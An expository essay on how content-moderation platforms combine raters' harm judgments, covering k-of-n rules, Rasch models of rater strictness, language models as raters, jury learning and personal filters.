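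One objection is that nothing makes 25% better than 20% or 30%. The noise guidelines seem to support this objection, since the night limit for road traffic would have been about 52 decibels instead of 45 if the group had kept its original 5% for disturbed sleep.

But every *k*-of-*n* rule has a percentage built into it, whether or not the platform chose it deliberately. The cost formula can be run backwards to find how much worse a rule treats leaving up what a rater finds harmful than removing what a rater accepts:

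| Flags needed out of five | Implied ratio *a*/*b* |
|---|---|
| 1 (strictest rater) | more than 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 4 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.67 |
| 5 (unanimity) | less than 0.25 |

Majority rule is the right choice only if the two costs are roughly equal. The strictest-rater rule implies a cost ratio above 4 on a panel of five and above 103 on a panel of 104, so a platform that hires more raters changes the ratio without meaning to. The mean threshold also implies a percentage, but it varies with the panel's thresholds. On the five-rater panel, 60% of the thresholds are below the mean. If the most lenient rater's threshold were 7 instead of 9, only 40% would be.

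This reply shows that a platform can't escape the choice by avoiding quantiles, but it doesn't show which percentage is right. To decide that, the platform needs evidence about how bad each kind of mistake is, though the table suggests that the evidence can be rough. On a panel of five, anyone who thinks a missed harm is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a wrongful removal should require two flags, so people who disagree about whether it is two or three times as bad can still agree on the rule.

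## The case for correcting each rater's strictness first

Under every rule so far, the result depends partly on which raters judge an item. If three strict raters see one comment and three lenient raters see a worse one, the milder comment may come down while the worse one stays up. A quantile rule doesn't prevent this if it takes its quantile from the few people on each panel. Some measurement researchers would therefore correct the judgments before choosing a rule. They see strictness as a fact about the rater, not the comment, so they think a platform should estimate it and remove it before combining the judgments.

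### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which treats each answer as the result of several separate influences and estimates them all together. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to hate speech. Their raters answered questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, often on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For any two neighbouring grades, the model predicts the odds of the higher one, which are its probability divided by the probability of the lower one:

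log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

- *θ* is the item score, an estimate of how hateful the comment is.
- *δ* is the difficulty of the question. Few comments call for genocide and many are disrespectful, so the genocide question has a higher difficulty than the one about respect.
- *α* is the rater parameter, which represents the rater's threshold.
- *τ*ₖ is the step between grades, such as the extra hatefulness it takes to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree".

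Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question about the same comment, and every term except the rater parameter is zero. A rater whose parameter is −1 has log-odds of +1 and flags the comment with probability 0.73. A rater whose parameter is +1 has log-odds of −1 and flags it with probability 0.27. If the comment's score rises to 1, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.50. With the other terms at zero, a rater is equally likely to flag or pass a comment whose score equals their own parameter.

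The Rasch model is therefore a threshold model with some randomness. The rater at −1 is more likely than the rater at +1 to flag any given comment, so the model cannot represent raters who order comments differently.

The sign of the rater parameter is easy to get wrong. Papers call the parameter "severity", which makes sense in exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks. But a rater who gives low marks for hatefulness is lenient, so high "severity" in this work means leniency. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) explains the sign carefully, but one of its sentences calls raters "more lenient" towards comments about their own group when the results show the opposite.

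### What the correction changes

Suppose three of four strict raters, all at −1, flag one comment, and two of four lenient raters, all at +1, flag another. By share of flags, the first comment is worse, at 75% against 50%. But strict raters flag more often, and once their strictness is taken into account, the best-fitting score is only 0.1 for the first comment and 1.0 for the second, which makes the second comment worse.

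But four yes-or-no answers are far too few to rely on. The difference between the two scores is 0.9, with a standard error of about 1.5. Asking each rater several questions about a comment makes the score more precise.

Correcting for strictness matters most when different raters judge different comments. If every rater answers the same questions about every comment, a Rasch model places the comments on a scale but ranks them exactly as their total ratings do, because each comment's score depends only on its total.

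An average of severity grades depends on how someone chose to number the scale. Rasch scores address this problem because they have a definite unit. An increase of 1 always multiplies the odds of a higher grade by about 2.7. If the model fits, a platform that averages has a reason to use this scale.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy and colleagues collected ratings of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Their 11,143 raters, all crowdworkers in the United States, answered ten questions about each comment. The questions covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanization, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacked or defended a group, and whether it was hate speech. The resulting scale runs from calls for genocide, through neutral remarks, to messages of support.

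Strictness would be impossible to estimate if each rater had judged a separate set of comments. A rater who flagged 60% of them might be strict, or might have received an unusually hateful batch. Kennedy and colleagues therefore made the batches overlap. They sorted comments into groups of four, with each group spread across the expected range of hatefulness, and put every group into four batches. Each rater received 20 of these comments and six more from a shared reference set. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which later reused the reference set, describes it as 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each.

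The overlap links all the raters in one network. Two raters who never judged the same comment can still be compared through others who share comments with both of them. This avoids a problem with HateXplain, in which two raters share about two posts on average. But a chain of comparisons works only if each rater is equally strict about every comment in the chain.

The item scores had a reliability of 94%, which means that about 94% of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences between comments and the rest is error. According to Kennedy and colleagues, that is enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. The rater parameters also had a reliability of 94%, which means that the raters differed in strictness by much more than the uncertainty in the estimates, not that they agreed.

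Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters don't need to give the same answers, as long as each is consistent. We should expect two raters with very different parameters to disagree about many comments. Agreement doesn't guarantee quality either, since several raters can share the same bias.

These reliabilities come from data that the researchers had already cleaned, partly by removing raters whose answers fitted the model badly. That gets rid of careless raters, but it may also have removed some disagreement about categories.

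A platform can't collect ratings for every new comment, so Kennedy and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the ten answers from the text. They gave it the rater's parameter as an extra input so it could predict how a strict or a lenient rater would answer. Scores based on its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the corrected scores, compared with 0.66 for Jigsaw's toxicity scores, although Jigsaw built those to measure something broader than hate speech.

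### Where language models fall on the human scale

AI models now do some of this rating, and the same method can measure their strictness. In a study published in August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the ten questions about the 70 reference comments. The researchers kept the item scores and question difficulties from the human data and estimated only the models' parameters and the steps between grades. All nine models fell below the median human, meaning they flagged comments more readily.

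| Model | Rater parameter | Chance of flagging when a rater at 0 has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

More capable models tended to be less strict. Across a larger set of 33 models, the rater parameter correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability. Capability therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation, and models from the same company could differ widely. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that changes in training, the spread of reasoning models or better judgment of nuance could explain the trend.

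If models and people differed only in strictness, a platform could subtract that difference and use their ratings interchangeably. Sachdeva and Boudol found some support for this when they built a separate scale from the models' ratings of 5,990 comments. That scale ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92.

But a model's strictness can depend on the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, so that genocide came near the start and sentiment near the end, most models flagged less readily. The change was statistically significant only for the four with the lowest capability scores: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a more hateful grade fell by almost half, a shift of about 0.6, which is enough to move it from near the bottom of the table to about the level of GPT-5.4. A platform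 would have to re-estimate a model's parameter whenever it changed the questionnaire.

The models' strictness also varied from question to question. On the general question of whether a comment was hate speech, all nine flagged more readily than their parameters predicted. On dehumanization, violence and genocide, they mostly flagged less readily. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people labeled it dehumanizing, but only 22% of the models did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. Both people and models labeled it violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models labeled it a call for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol think that models answer the questions about extreme harm more literally and apply the label "hate speech" more broadly. Subtracting a single number cannot correct both tendencies, because they run in opposite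 directions.

### When strictness depends on the target

A rater's strictness can also vary, particularly with the group that a comment attacks. Sachdeva and colleagues studied 4,276 Black or white raters from the hate speech corpus who had judged comments targeting each of the two groups. They estimated each rater's strictness separately for the two kinds of comment. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing a more hateful grade were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white rater, they were 0.97 times as high, so the target made almost no difference.

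An odds ratio of 1.42 would raise a 50% chance of a flag to 59%. That increase is much smaller than the gap between the raters at −1 and +1, but it is systematic, so collecting more ratings from the same mix of people won't remove it. If most of the raters are white, comments attacking Black people will get lower scores than a mostly Black pool would give them, even after correcting for each rater's overall strictness.

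Sachdeva and colleagues also compared eight racial groups and found that most flagged attacks on their own group more readily. The effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters. They found shifts related to politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not to income or education.

For most individual raters, the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence that those raters were consistent, because each had judged only about six relevant comments on average. The evidence on language models comes from many more judgments per rater. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine models on comments about 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 model-group combinations showed a significant shift. Every model flagged attacks on Muslims more readily than its overall parameter predicted, and most flagged attacks on gay people less readily.

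One solution is to give each rater a separate parameter for each target. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) did this in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, where 857 Americans judged 56 posts from Gab, seven about each of eight groups. They fitted a Rasch model for each group, which gave every rater eight numbers. In their version, a higher number means that the rater flags posts *more* readily.

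Raters were more likely to flag posts about a group if they thought the group was competent. Their tendency to flag rose by 0.07 for each extra point of competence on an eight-point scale, or about 0.5 from the bottom of the scale to the top. How warm they considered the group made no significant difference. A platform might want to correct the strictness of a rater who passes an insult because they look down on its target, but one overall number for that rater's strictness would miss the pattern.

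Separate parameters have drawbacks. Each of these numbers rests on only seven yes-or-no answers, and estimating eight numbers as precisely as one takes about eight times as many answers. Separate parameters also can't reveal a bias that all raters share. If every rater is too lenient about attacks on immigrants, the ratings will look the same as if the attacks were milder, and the model will give those comments lower scores.

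It is also unclear what the correction should remove. UC Berkeley D-Lab's page for the dataset describes the rater parameter as "survey interpretation bias", which suggests an error. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because they think there is no true label for raters to depart from. Subtracting a rater's strictness makes sense if strict raters see the same harms as others and only rate them more severely, but it could discard evidence if they see harms that others miss.

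### Judging raters without a shared scale

Mishra and colleagues object to the shared scale. A Rasch model, like the related models they discuss, places everyone's perceptions on a single scale and treats whatever doesn't fit as error. They propose two measures that show only whether a rater's own scores track severity, without estimating how strict the rater is.

Both measures need a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe. These labels can come from trained raters who follow written guidelines, or from the rest of the crowd. For a crowd reference, the researchers set the boundary between safe and unsafe at each point on the scale in turn, repeat the calculation, and average the results, so they don't have to choose one threshold.

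The first measure, *monotonic precision area*, is based on the share of items at each of a rater's scores that are unsafe according to the reference. If the scores are meaningful, this share should rise from each score to the next. The measure compares each score with every lower score. Each comparison takes the unsafe share at the higher score and subtracts the highest share found at any score up to and including the lower one. The result is the sum of these differences divided by the largest possible sum. Suppose a rater uses a scale from 0 to 2, and the unsafe shares are 10%, 40% and 90%. The score of 1 contributes 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1), and the score of 2 contributes 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) and 0.5 (0.9 − 0.4). The total is 1.6 out of a possible 2, so the result is 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. If the shares were 10%, 90% and 40%, so that a 2 was a weaker sign of danger than a 1, the result would be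 0.3.

The other measure, *weighted recall area*, is the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen unsafe item higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A rater who does well on this measure and badly on monotonic precision area separates safe items from unsafe ones, but the difference between their 2 and their 3 means little. Neither measure penalizes strictness itself. If a rater added one to every score without exceeding the top of the scale, both results would stay the same.

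Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to ratings of AI-generated images by 30 groups defined by ethnicity, gender and age. Groups of Black raters had the lowest results on both measures when the reference came from the rest of the crowd, but not when it came from trained raters. This difference is hard to explain by carelessness, because the scores were the same in both comparisons. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may miss harms that historically marginalized groups perceive, while the guidelines covered them. In a model with one shared scale, this disagreement could have appeared as poor fit, and a researcher might then have removed the raters.

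The measures are a useful check on the correction but can't replace it, because they evaluate raters and don't score items. A platform that used them would still need a way to combine the ratings.

### The corrected score still needs a cut-off

Even if the correction works perfectly, it only tells the platform how severe each comment is. The platform still has to decide how severe a comment must be before removing it. Kennedy and colleagues propose cut-offs that divide their score into the levels in their theory of hate speech, but someone has to choose the level at which removal begins.

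The Rasch model's predictions depend only on the differences between item scores and rater parameters, so adding 1 to all of them leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore have to decide where zero is, and they often put it at the average rater.

Centring the scale on the average rater can bring the average threshold back unnoticed. On the panel with thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the mean is 5.2, so the centred thresholds are −3.2, −1.2, −0.2, 0.8 and 3.8. A comment with a severity of 5.1 scores −0.1, and one at 5.4 scores 0.2. If the platform removes everything above zero, it keeps the first comment and removes the second, as it would under the mean-threshold rule. Centring on the median rater would reproduce majority rule, and centring on the strictest would reproduce the strictest-rater rule.

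Every cut-off on the corrected score is the threshold of some possible rater, and the correction gives no basis for choosing one over another. This is a problem for anyone who favours the correction because it removes the raters' thresholds from the decision.

Correcting for strictness helps a platform apply the rule it chooses. Once it has a strictness parameter for every rater, it can set the threshold at a low quantile of its whole workforce and apply that threshold to every comment, whoever judged it. Errors in the parameters make raters seem to differ more than they do, which pushes low quantiles too low, but with a reliability of 94% they inflate the spread by only about 3%.

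### Comparisons and best–worst scaling

Another way to remove strictness is never to collect it. If raters say which of two comments is worse, the answer depends on the difference between the comments' scores, and the rater parameter cancels out:

(*θ*₁ − *α*) − (*θ*₂ − *α*) = *θ*₁ − *θ*₂

The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into scores, assumes that the difference between two comments' severity scores equals the log-odds that a rater will choose the first as worse. If the scores differ by 1, raters pick the more severe comment 73% of the time, whether they are strict or lenient. A platform using this method doesn't have to estimate anyone's strictness, which removes one source of error in its scores.

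Comparing every pair would take too long, since 100 comments form 4,950 pairs. Best–worst scaling is faster. A rater sees four items and picks the most and least severe, which settles five of the six possible pairs and leaves only the order of the middle two unknown.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) used this method to estimate how much damage a wrong answer from an AI model could do. The team arranged 15,000 questions from subjects including medicine, law and mathematics into 18,750 sets of four. Language models picked the question in each set where a mistake would have the worst consequences and the one where it would matter least. Lei and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices.

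As a check, 25 students judged sets drawn from 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking and the AI models' ranking correlated at 0.71, and agreement rose as the researchers pooled more judgments from either group. The remaining differences can't come from strictness, because the method doesn't record it. They may reflect different ideas of which harms are worse, or different guesses about what a person would do with a wrong answer.

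Pairwise comparisons are less reliable for harmless comments. Jigsaw, which switched to them for its contest on ranking comments, warned that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic. The resulting ranking of harmless comments therefore means little.

A bigger limitation is that comparisons can't show where harm begins, since strict and lenient raters who rank comments alike give the same answers. Lei and colleagues faced a version of this problem. Their comparisons showed how serious each mistake was relative to the others, but they had to choose the absolute unit themselves. They set the penalty for a mistake on the median question at twice the reward for a correct answer, citing research on how people weigh losses against gains.

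That choice can change what a model ought to do. Lei and colleagues set the penalty for refusing a question that has an answer at 2. If the penalty for a mistake is *L*, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (*L* − 2) / (*L* + 1). For the median question, *L* is 2, so the model should answer no matter how unsure it is. If they had set the median penalty at 20, which would fit the comparisons equally well, the model would need to be at least 86% sure before answering that question.

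A platform that wants to know where harm begins has to ask its raters where they draw the line, as well as which comments are worse. Once comparisons have put 100 comments in order of severity, a rater who accepts the order and judges consistently can find their own threshold by answering whether a comment is harmful at most seven times. They start in the middle of the list and halve the remaining range with each answer.

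## The case for keeping several thresholds

A platform that knows its raters' thresholds doesn't always have to combine them. If it applies a single threshold to the panel with thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, it overrules somebody. If those five people were users with their own filters, the platform could hide an item with a severity of 5.5 from the first three and show it to the other two without overruling anyone.

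Keeping several thresholds works best for content that affects only the people who see it. Feinberg considered an offense less serious if people could easily avoid it, and a good filter makes almost any post easy to avoid. Removing the post for everyone would then deprive lenient users of it without protecting strict users any further.

Sometimes a platform still needs one decision about an item. Supporters of keeping several thresholds would have the platform predict how each rater or group would judge the item, then say openly whose judgment counts. Publishing only how the raters split would leave that choice unsettled.

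### How jury learning works

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built the best-known system of this kind. They used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had scored from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had also given their gender, race, politics and other details. The system works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment. It combines a language model, which processes the text, with a recommender system like those that guess how a viewer would rate a film.
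2. Someone at the platform fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by describing the jurors. They might ask for six women and six men, or give four seats to Black women.
3. The software picks raters at random who fit the descriptions, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median result. A comment counts as toxic if that result is at least 1, or "slightly toxic".

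The predictions missed individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which predicts the same score for everyone. A version given only raters' groups missed by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Gordon and colleagues also cite earlier work on the same data in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater made predictions far more accurate. This adjustment corrects for strictness, so its success suggests that differences in threshold, or in how people use the scale, explain much of the disagreement.

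The choice of jury made a difference too. Sixteen moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit designed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in the original data. On average, their juries reversed about 14% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Raters were more divided over the reversed comments, with random pairs disagreeing about 46% of them and 37% of the others.

### Letting the targeted group decide

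A moderator who picks a jury may not realize whom a comment attacks, or may choose jurors likely to confirm their own view. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, therefore automated the choice. One model identifies the group a comment could harm. Another predicts how individual raters would score the comment, using their demographic details and their answers to a survey about online content. The system then uses the predicted scores of raters who belong to the targeted group.

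This reduced the error in predicting the group's average score by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59 points. Unlike the strictest-rater rule, the method directly follows the judgments of the people exposed to a harm. But it can rely on the wrong people's judgments if the system names the wrong group. When Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 comments by hand, the system had named exactly the right groups for 58% of them and at least one right group for 81%.

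Group membership was also a weak guide to individual scores. Predicting a rater's scores from race alone gave an error of 0.88, the same as using no information about the rater. All the demographic details together reduced the error to 0.79, and adding the survey answers reduced it to 0.69. The most useful single question was whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem, which is close to asking how strict they are. Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as if its members all agreed, and against using predictions instead of recruiting its members.

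### PluriHarms

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) later tested personal predictions on requests to AI systems. It asked 100 Americans to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Asking about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and asking how to traffic children across borders marked the top.

To get borderline cases, the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless (level 0) to clearly harmful (level 1). They chose 150 of the 62,612 results, and 64% of those 150 were at levels 0.4 to 0.6. People's ratings broadly followed the intended levels, with a correlation of 0.59.

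Raters disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. Differences in threshold would produce this pattern in yes-or-no flags, because almost everyone's threshold falls between the extremes. In scores, the pattern is weaker evidence of different thresholds, because a scale with fixed ends and an example at each end leaves less room to disagree at the extremes. However, all 100 people rated all 150 prompts, so researchers could check whether the raters ranked the prompts alike.

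Li and colleagues also found that the content of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm or crime, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones. People may still have different thresholds, but these traits predict them poorly. Choosing a jury by demographics may therefore be a poor way to represent strict and lenient people.

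Traits also affected how raters responded to particular content. For example, raters who leaned towards authority and power, rather than concern for others' welfare, gave more weight to sexual content and less to child harm. The effects were small, but a single threshold for each rater can't capture them.

Models predicted a person's ratings more accurately from that person's other ratings than from the group's average. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, 23% lower than the 25.4 points when it used the group's average ratings instead. GPT-5 did about equally well, with errors of 19.5 and 25.6 points.

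An error of almost 20 points is still large for a user who wants to block everything they would rate 50 or higher. The system will often block a prompt they would rate 40 or allow one they would rate 60. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how people use the rating scale, since Li and colleagues asked how harmful each prompt was, not whether an AI system should refuse it.

### A filter that learns from its user

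Few people would rate 100 prompts before using a website. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that starts from typical thresholds and adjusts them as it is used. It keeps a threshold for each of ten features, such as insult and violence. If a new user's threshold for insults is 0.5 and they hide a comment that scores 0.3, the filter moves the threshold about 30% of the way towards the comment's score, to 0.44. After 100 ratings, it would move a threshold of 0.5 only 10% of the way, to 0.48. If the user leaves up a comment that scores well above the threshold, the filter raises the threshold.

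The researchers tested the filter on 100 raters from Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech data, chosen to range from very strict to very lenient. On a measure that balances missed harms against false alarms, one filter for everyone scored 61.8 out of 100. A single language model given each person's thresholds scored 74.5, and the full system, in which several models use one another's outputs, scored 81.5.

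Nearly all of the full system's mistakes were hiding comments that raters had accepted. It caught 750 of the 752 comments they considered hateful, but also hid 311 of the 950 they had accepted. A lenient user who wants to see more than the platform allows by default may be unhappy with a filter that hides a third of what they would accept. Gajewska and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that seeing harmful content is usually worse for a user than missing harmless content. But personal filters are meant to let users make that trade-off themselves.

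### Who uses filters, and how

Many platforms already offer simpler controls. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes word filters, on-off switches for toxic content and sliders that set how much of it to show. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter (now X) all had word filters or sensitivity settings by then. The paper cites a survey of 983 American adults, 52.4% of whom preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for hate speech.

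People are less enthusiastic about strict settings in practice. Many of the 24 users whom Jhaver and colleagues interviewed resisted them because they feared missing relevant posts or wanted to hear other people out. Interviewees also wanted clearer definitions and examples of what a setting would hide. Without examples, a user can't tell whether "medium" on a slider is close to their own threshold.

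*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) examines a filter on the neighborhood network Nextdoor that hid some offensive comments unless users chose "All Comments". Users chose that option in under 1% of the cases where it appeared, perhaps because they were happy with the default or didn't notice the switch. Either way, the platform's default effectively set the threshold for nearly everyone.

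Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,067 British adults for *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms* and found that more than 80% had used at least one of seven safety tools. But the seven included unfollowing, blocking and reporting, which people typically use after seeing something they dislike. Fewer people knew about preventive tools, such as settings that change what appears in a feed. People who had already seen harmful content were more likely to use the tools, and women and people with better digital skills were more likely to use some of them. Someone who has not yet come across a harm, or who struggles with settings menus, may therefore get less protection from a threshold they set themselves than from a common one.

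Part of the problem may be that the settings are hard to find. Bright and colleagues describe a US study in which people had trouble locating their feed settings, but 94% changed at least one after finding them.

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, has built personal moderation settings into its design. Its moderation service attaches labels such as "rude", "intolerant" or "porn" to posts. Depending on the label, the default is to hide the post, show a warning or just display the label, and users can change these defaults. Since March 2024, users have also been able to subscribe to labels from other organizations and individuals, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). Users' settings are private, so outsiders can't easily tell how many people change them.

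These settings work only on labeled posts. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 random posts and judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as the service had labeled. Even a user who hides every labeled post will therefore still see most of what the researchers considered harmful. Labels can also arrive late. The median delay was about seven seconds for "porn" but 8.4 days for "rude", by which time most readers have probably seen the post.

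### Standards for particular communities

Some groups want different standards from the general public's, not just a lower threshold. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, July 2026) presents guidelines for AI-generated images of people who are blind or have low vision and of people with dwarfism. Disability experts wrote the guidelines, and advocacy organizations checked them. The guidelines rule out, for example, showing blind people wearing blindfolds in daily life, or adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters.

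The team generated 1,200 images for each community, using prompts that community members had written. General-purpose safety detectors flagged none of them, but the experts found that 32.2% of the images of blind people and 37.5% of the images of people with dwarfism broke the guidelines.

A stricter setting on those detectors probably wouldn't help with this category disagreement, because they are designed to detect things like violence, hate and sexual content, and a picture of a man in a blindfold contains none of them. When given only the written guidelines, six of ten general-purpose models caught almost nothing. With examples added or the guidelines turned into yes-or-no questions, the best scores were 0.50 for blindness and 0.78 for dwarfism, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Existing detectors score about 0.9 on the harms they were designed for.

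Xu and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to change a community's guidelines. Members of a community also have different thresholds, so a group standard still needs a way to combine them.

### Harms to people who never see the post

Personal filters protect someone much less when a post harms them by influencing other people. If a post gives Ana's home address and urges readers to frighten her, hiding it from her own feed won't stop anyone from turning up at her door. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of moderation tools for disabled users, makes the same point about hateful posts, which other people can still see after one user filters them. The images in Xu and colleagues' study could do subtler harm by affecting how employers and teachers see disabled people, which a blind person's own settings wouldn't prevent.

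Filters might help third parties indirectly if they led people to post less abuse, but neither Nextdoor trial significantly changed how much offensive content users created. The first, with 100,000 users, reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%. The second, with another 100,000, reduced views of offensive posts by 95%.

If an AI system applied each user's own threshold of harm, it could favor the user over the people the user might hurt. Someone who saw nothing wrong with trafficking children, for example, could get instructions for doing it.

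Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. When a platform deletes a post, lenient users can't see it either. The law can require a common threshold as well. Bluesky runs separate labeling services for five countries to comply with local legal demands, and users connecting from those countries can't change the settings.

Gajewska and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The platform enforces a minimum standard for everyone, and users adjust their filters only for content that passes it. Users could subscribe to settings from an organization they trust, so that the people who suffer most abuse aren't left to do all the work. If the platform removed everything at 8 or above, only the member of our panel with a threshold of 9 would lose items they wanted to keep, those between 8 and 9. The other four could set stricter thresholds for themselves. But the minimum standard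 is itself a single threshold, so the platform still needs a rule for choosing it.

### Who chooses the jury?

Jury learning has a similar problem, because whoever picks the jurors largely decides the threshold. Suppose a strict group's thresholds average 3 and a lenient group's average 6. If jurors' scores rise evenly with severity, a jury that averages those scores has a threshold equal to the mean of its members' thresholds. A jury of twelve from the lenient group has a threshold of 6, and each seat given to the strict group lowers it by 0.25. A moderator who wants a threshold of 4.5 can get it by splitting the seats equally, and can describe the result as balanced.

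The system also averages scores within each jury, so it has the weaknesses of the mean. Taking the median of 100 juries reduces the effect of an unusual draw, but each jury's score is still an average.

Gordon and colleagues accept that someone could pick a biased jury, and that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They reply that majority voting also has an implicit jury, but its makeup isn't disclosed. In their data, that jury was 74% white. If a platform publishes the makeup of its jury, users can object to it, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes jurors for improper reasons. The researchers also suggest letting the public try different juries to see how the decisions change.

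This is an advantage only if the platform publishes the jury's makeup. Users would not learn much from demographics alone, because two juries with the same mix of race, gender and politics can have quite different thresholds. The platform should also show its jury's threshold, for example by publishing the mildest comments it removes and the worst ones it leaves up.

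## Do strict raters see more harm or only mark harder?

Ana might flag more comments than Ben for any of three reasons. She may know something he doesn't, such as how often people quit a site after a week of insults. She may just mark harder, because she is tired or because she uses the word "harmful" for milder comments than he does. Or they may agree on the facts, but she cares more than he does about protecting the person being insulted, relative to the freedom to be rude.

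A platform has reason to treat these cases differently. If Ana is better informed, overruling her by majority vote or subtracting her rater parameter discards information. If she marks harder out of habit, the strictest-rater rule lets the rater with the most extreme habit decide. If her values differ from Ben's, she is no better informed than he is, but she also isn't making an error that a statistician should correct.

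Some kinds of knowledge also change how a rater ranks the comments. If only Ana recognizes a coded insult, she ranks it above ordinary rudeness and Ben ranks it below, so theirs is a category disagreement. Knowledge lowers her threshold without changing her ranking only when it is general, like knowing that insults of every kind do more damage than people think. So if two raters rank every comment the same way, the stricter one isn't stricter because she spots particular harms that the other misses.

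### Raters who contradict themselves

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict raters are consistent. If strictness were mostly a matter of mood or inattention, we might expect them to be erratic. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences.) The paper uses the PluriHarms ratings and a second dataset, PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies by how much they liked them.

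Software that measures how close two texts are in meaning picked out pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. Ratings that differed by 15 points or more out of 100 counted as inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) were inconsistent. In PRISM, the rate was 20% in a set of 683 comparisons but 55% in a larger pool of about 44,000. One PRISM rater saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

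The 36% overstates how often raters contradicted themselves. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was worse than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. About half the raters scored the second more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought they should. Their tables imply that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons were sensible distinctions of this kind.

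By a narrower count in the same paper, 78 of the 673 comparisons (11.6%) were seriously inconsistent. In 47 of these, a rater gave two equivalent prompts scores more than 30 points apart. In the other 31, the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. Even this count may be slightly high. One rater scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another, but raters scored the first wording 15 points higher on average, so many of them seem to have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

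The link with strictness comes from another measure, the inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size from all the rater's scores.

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Raters with below-median ratios rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other raters did. The correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65, which is strong for data of this kind.

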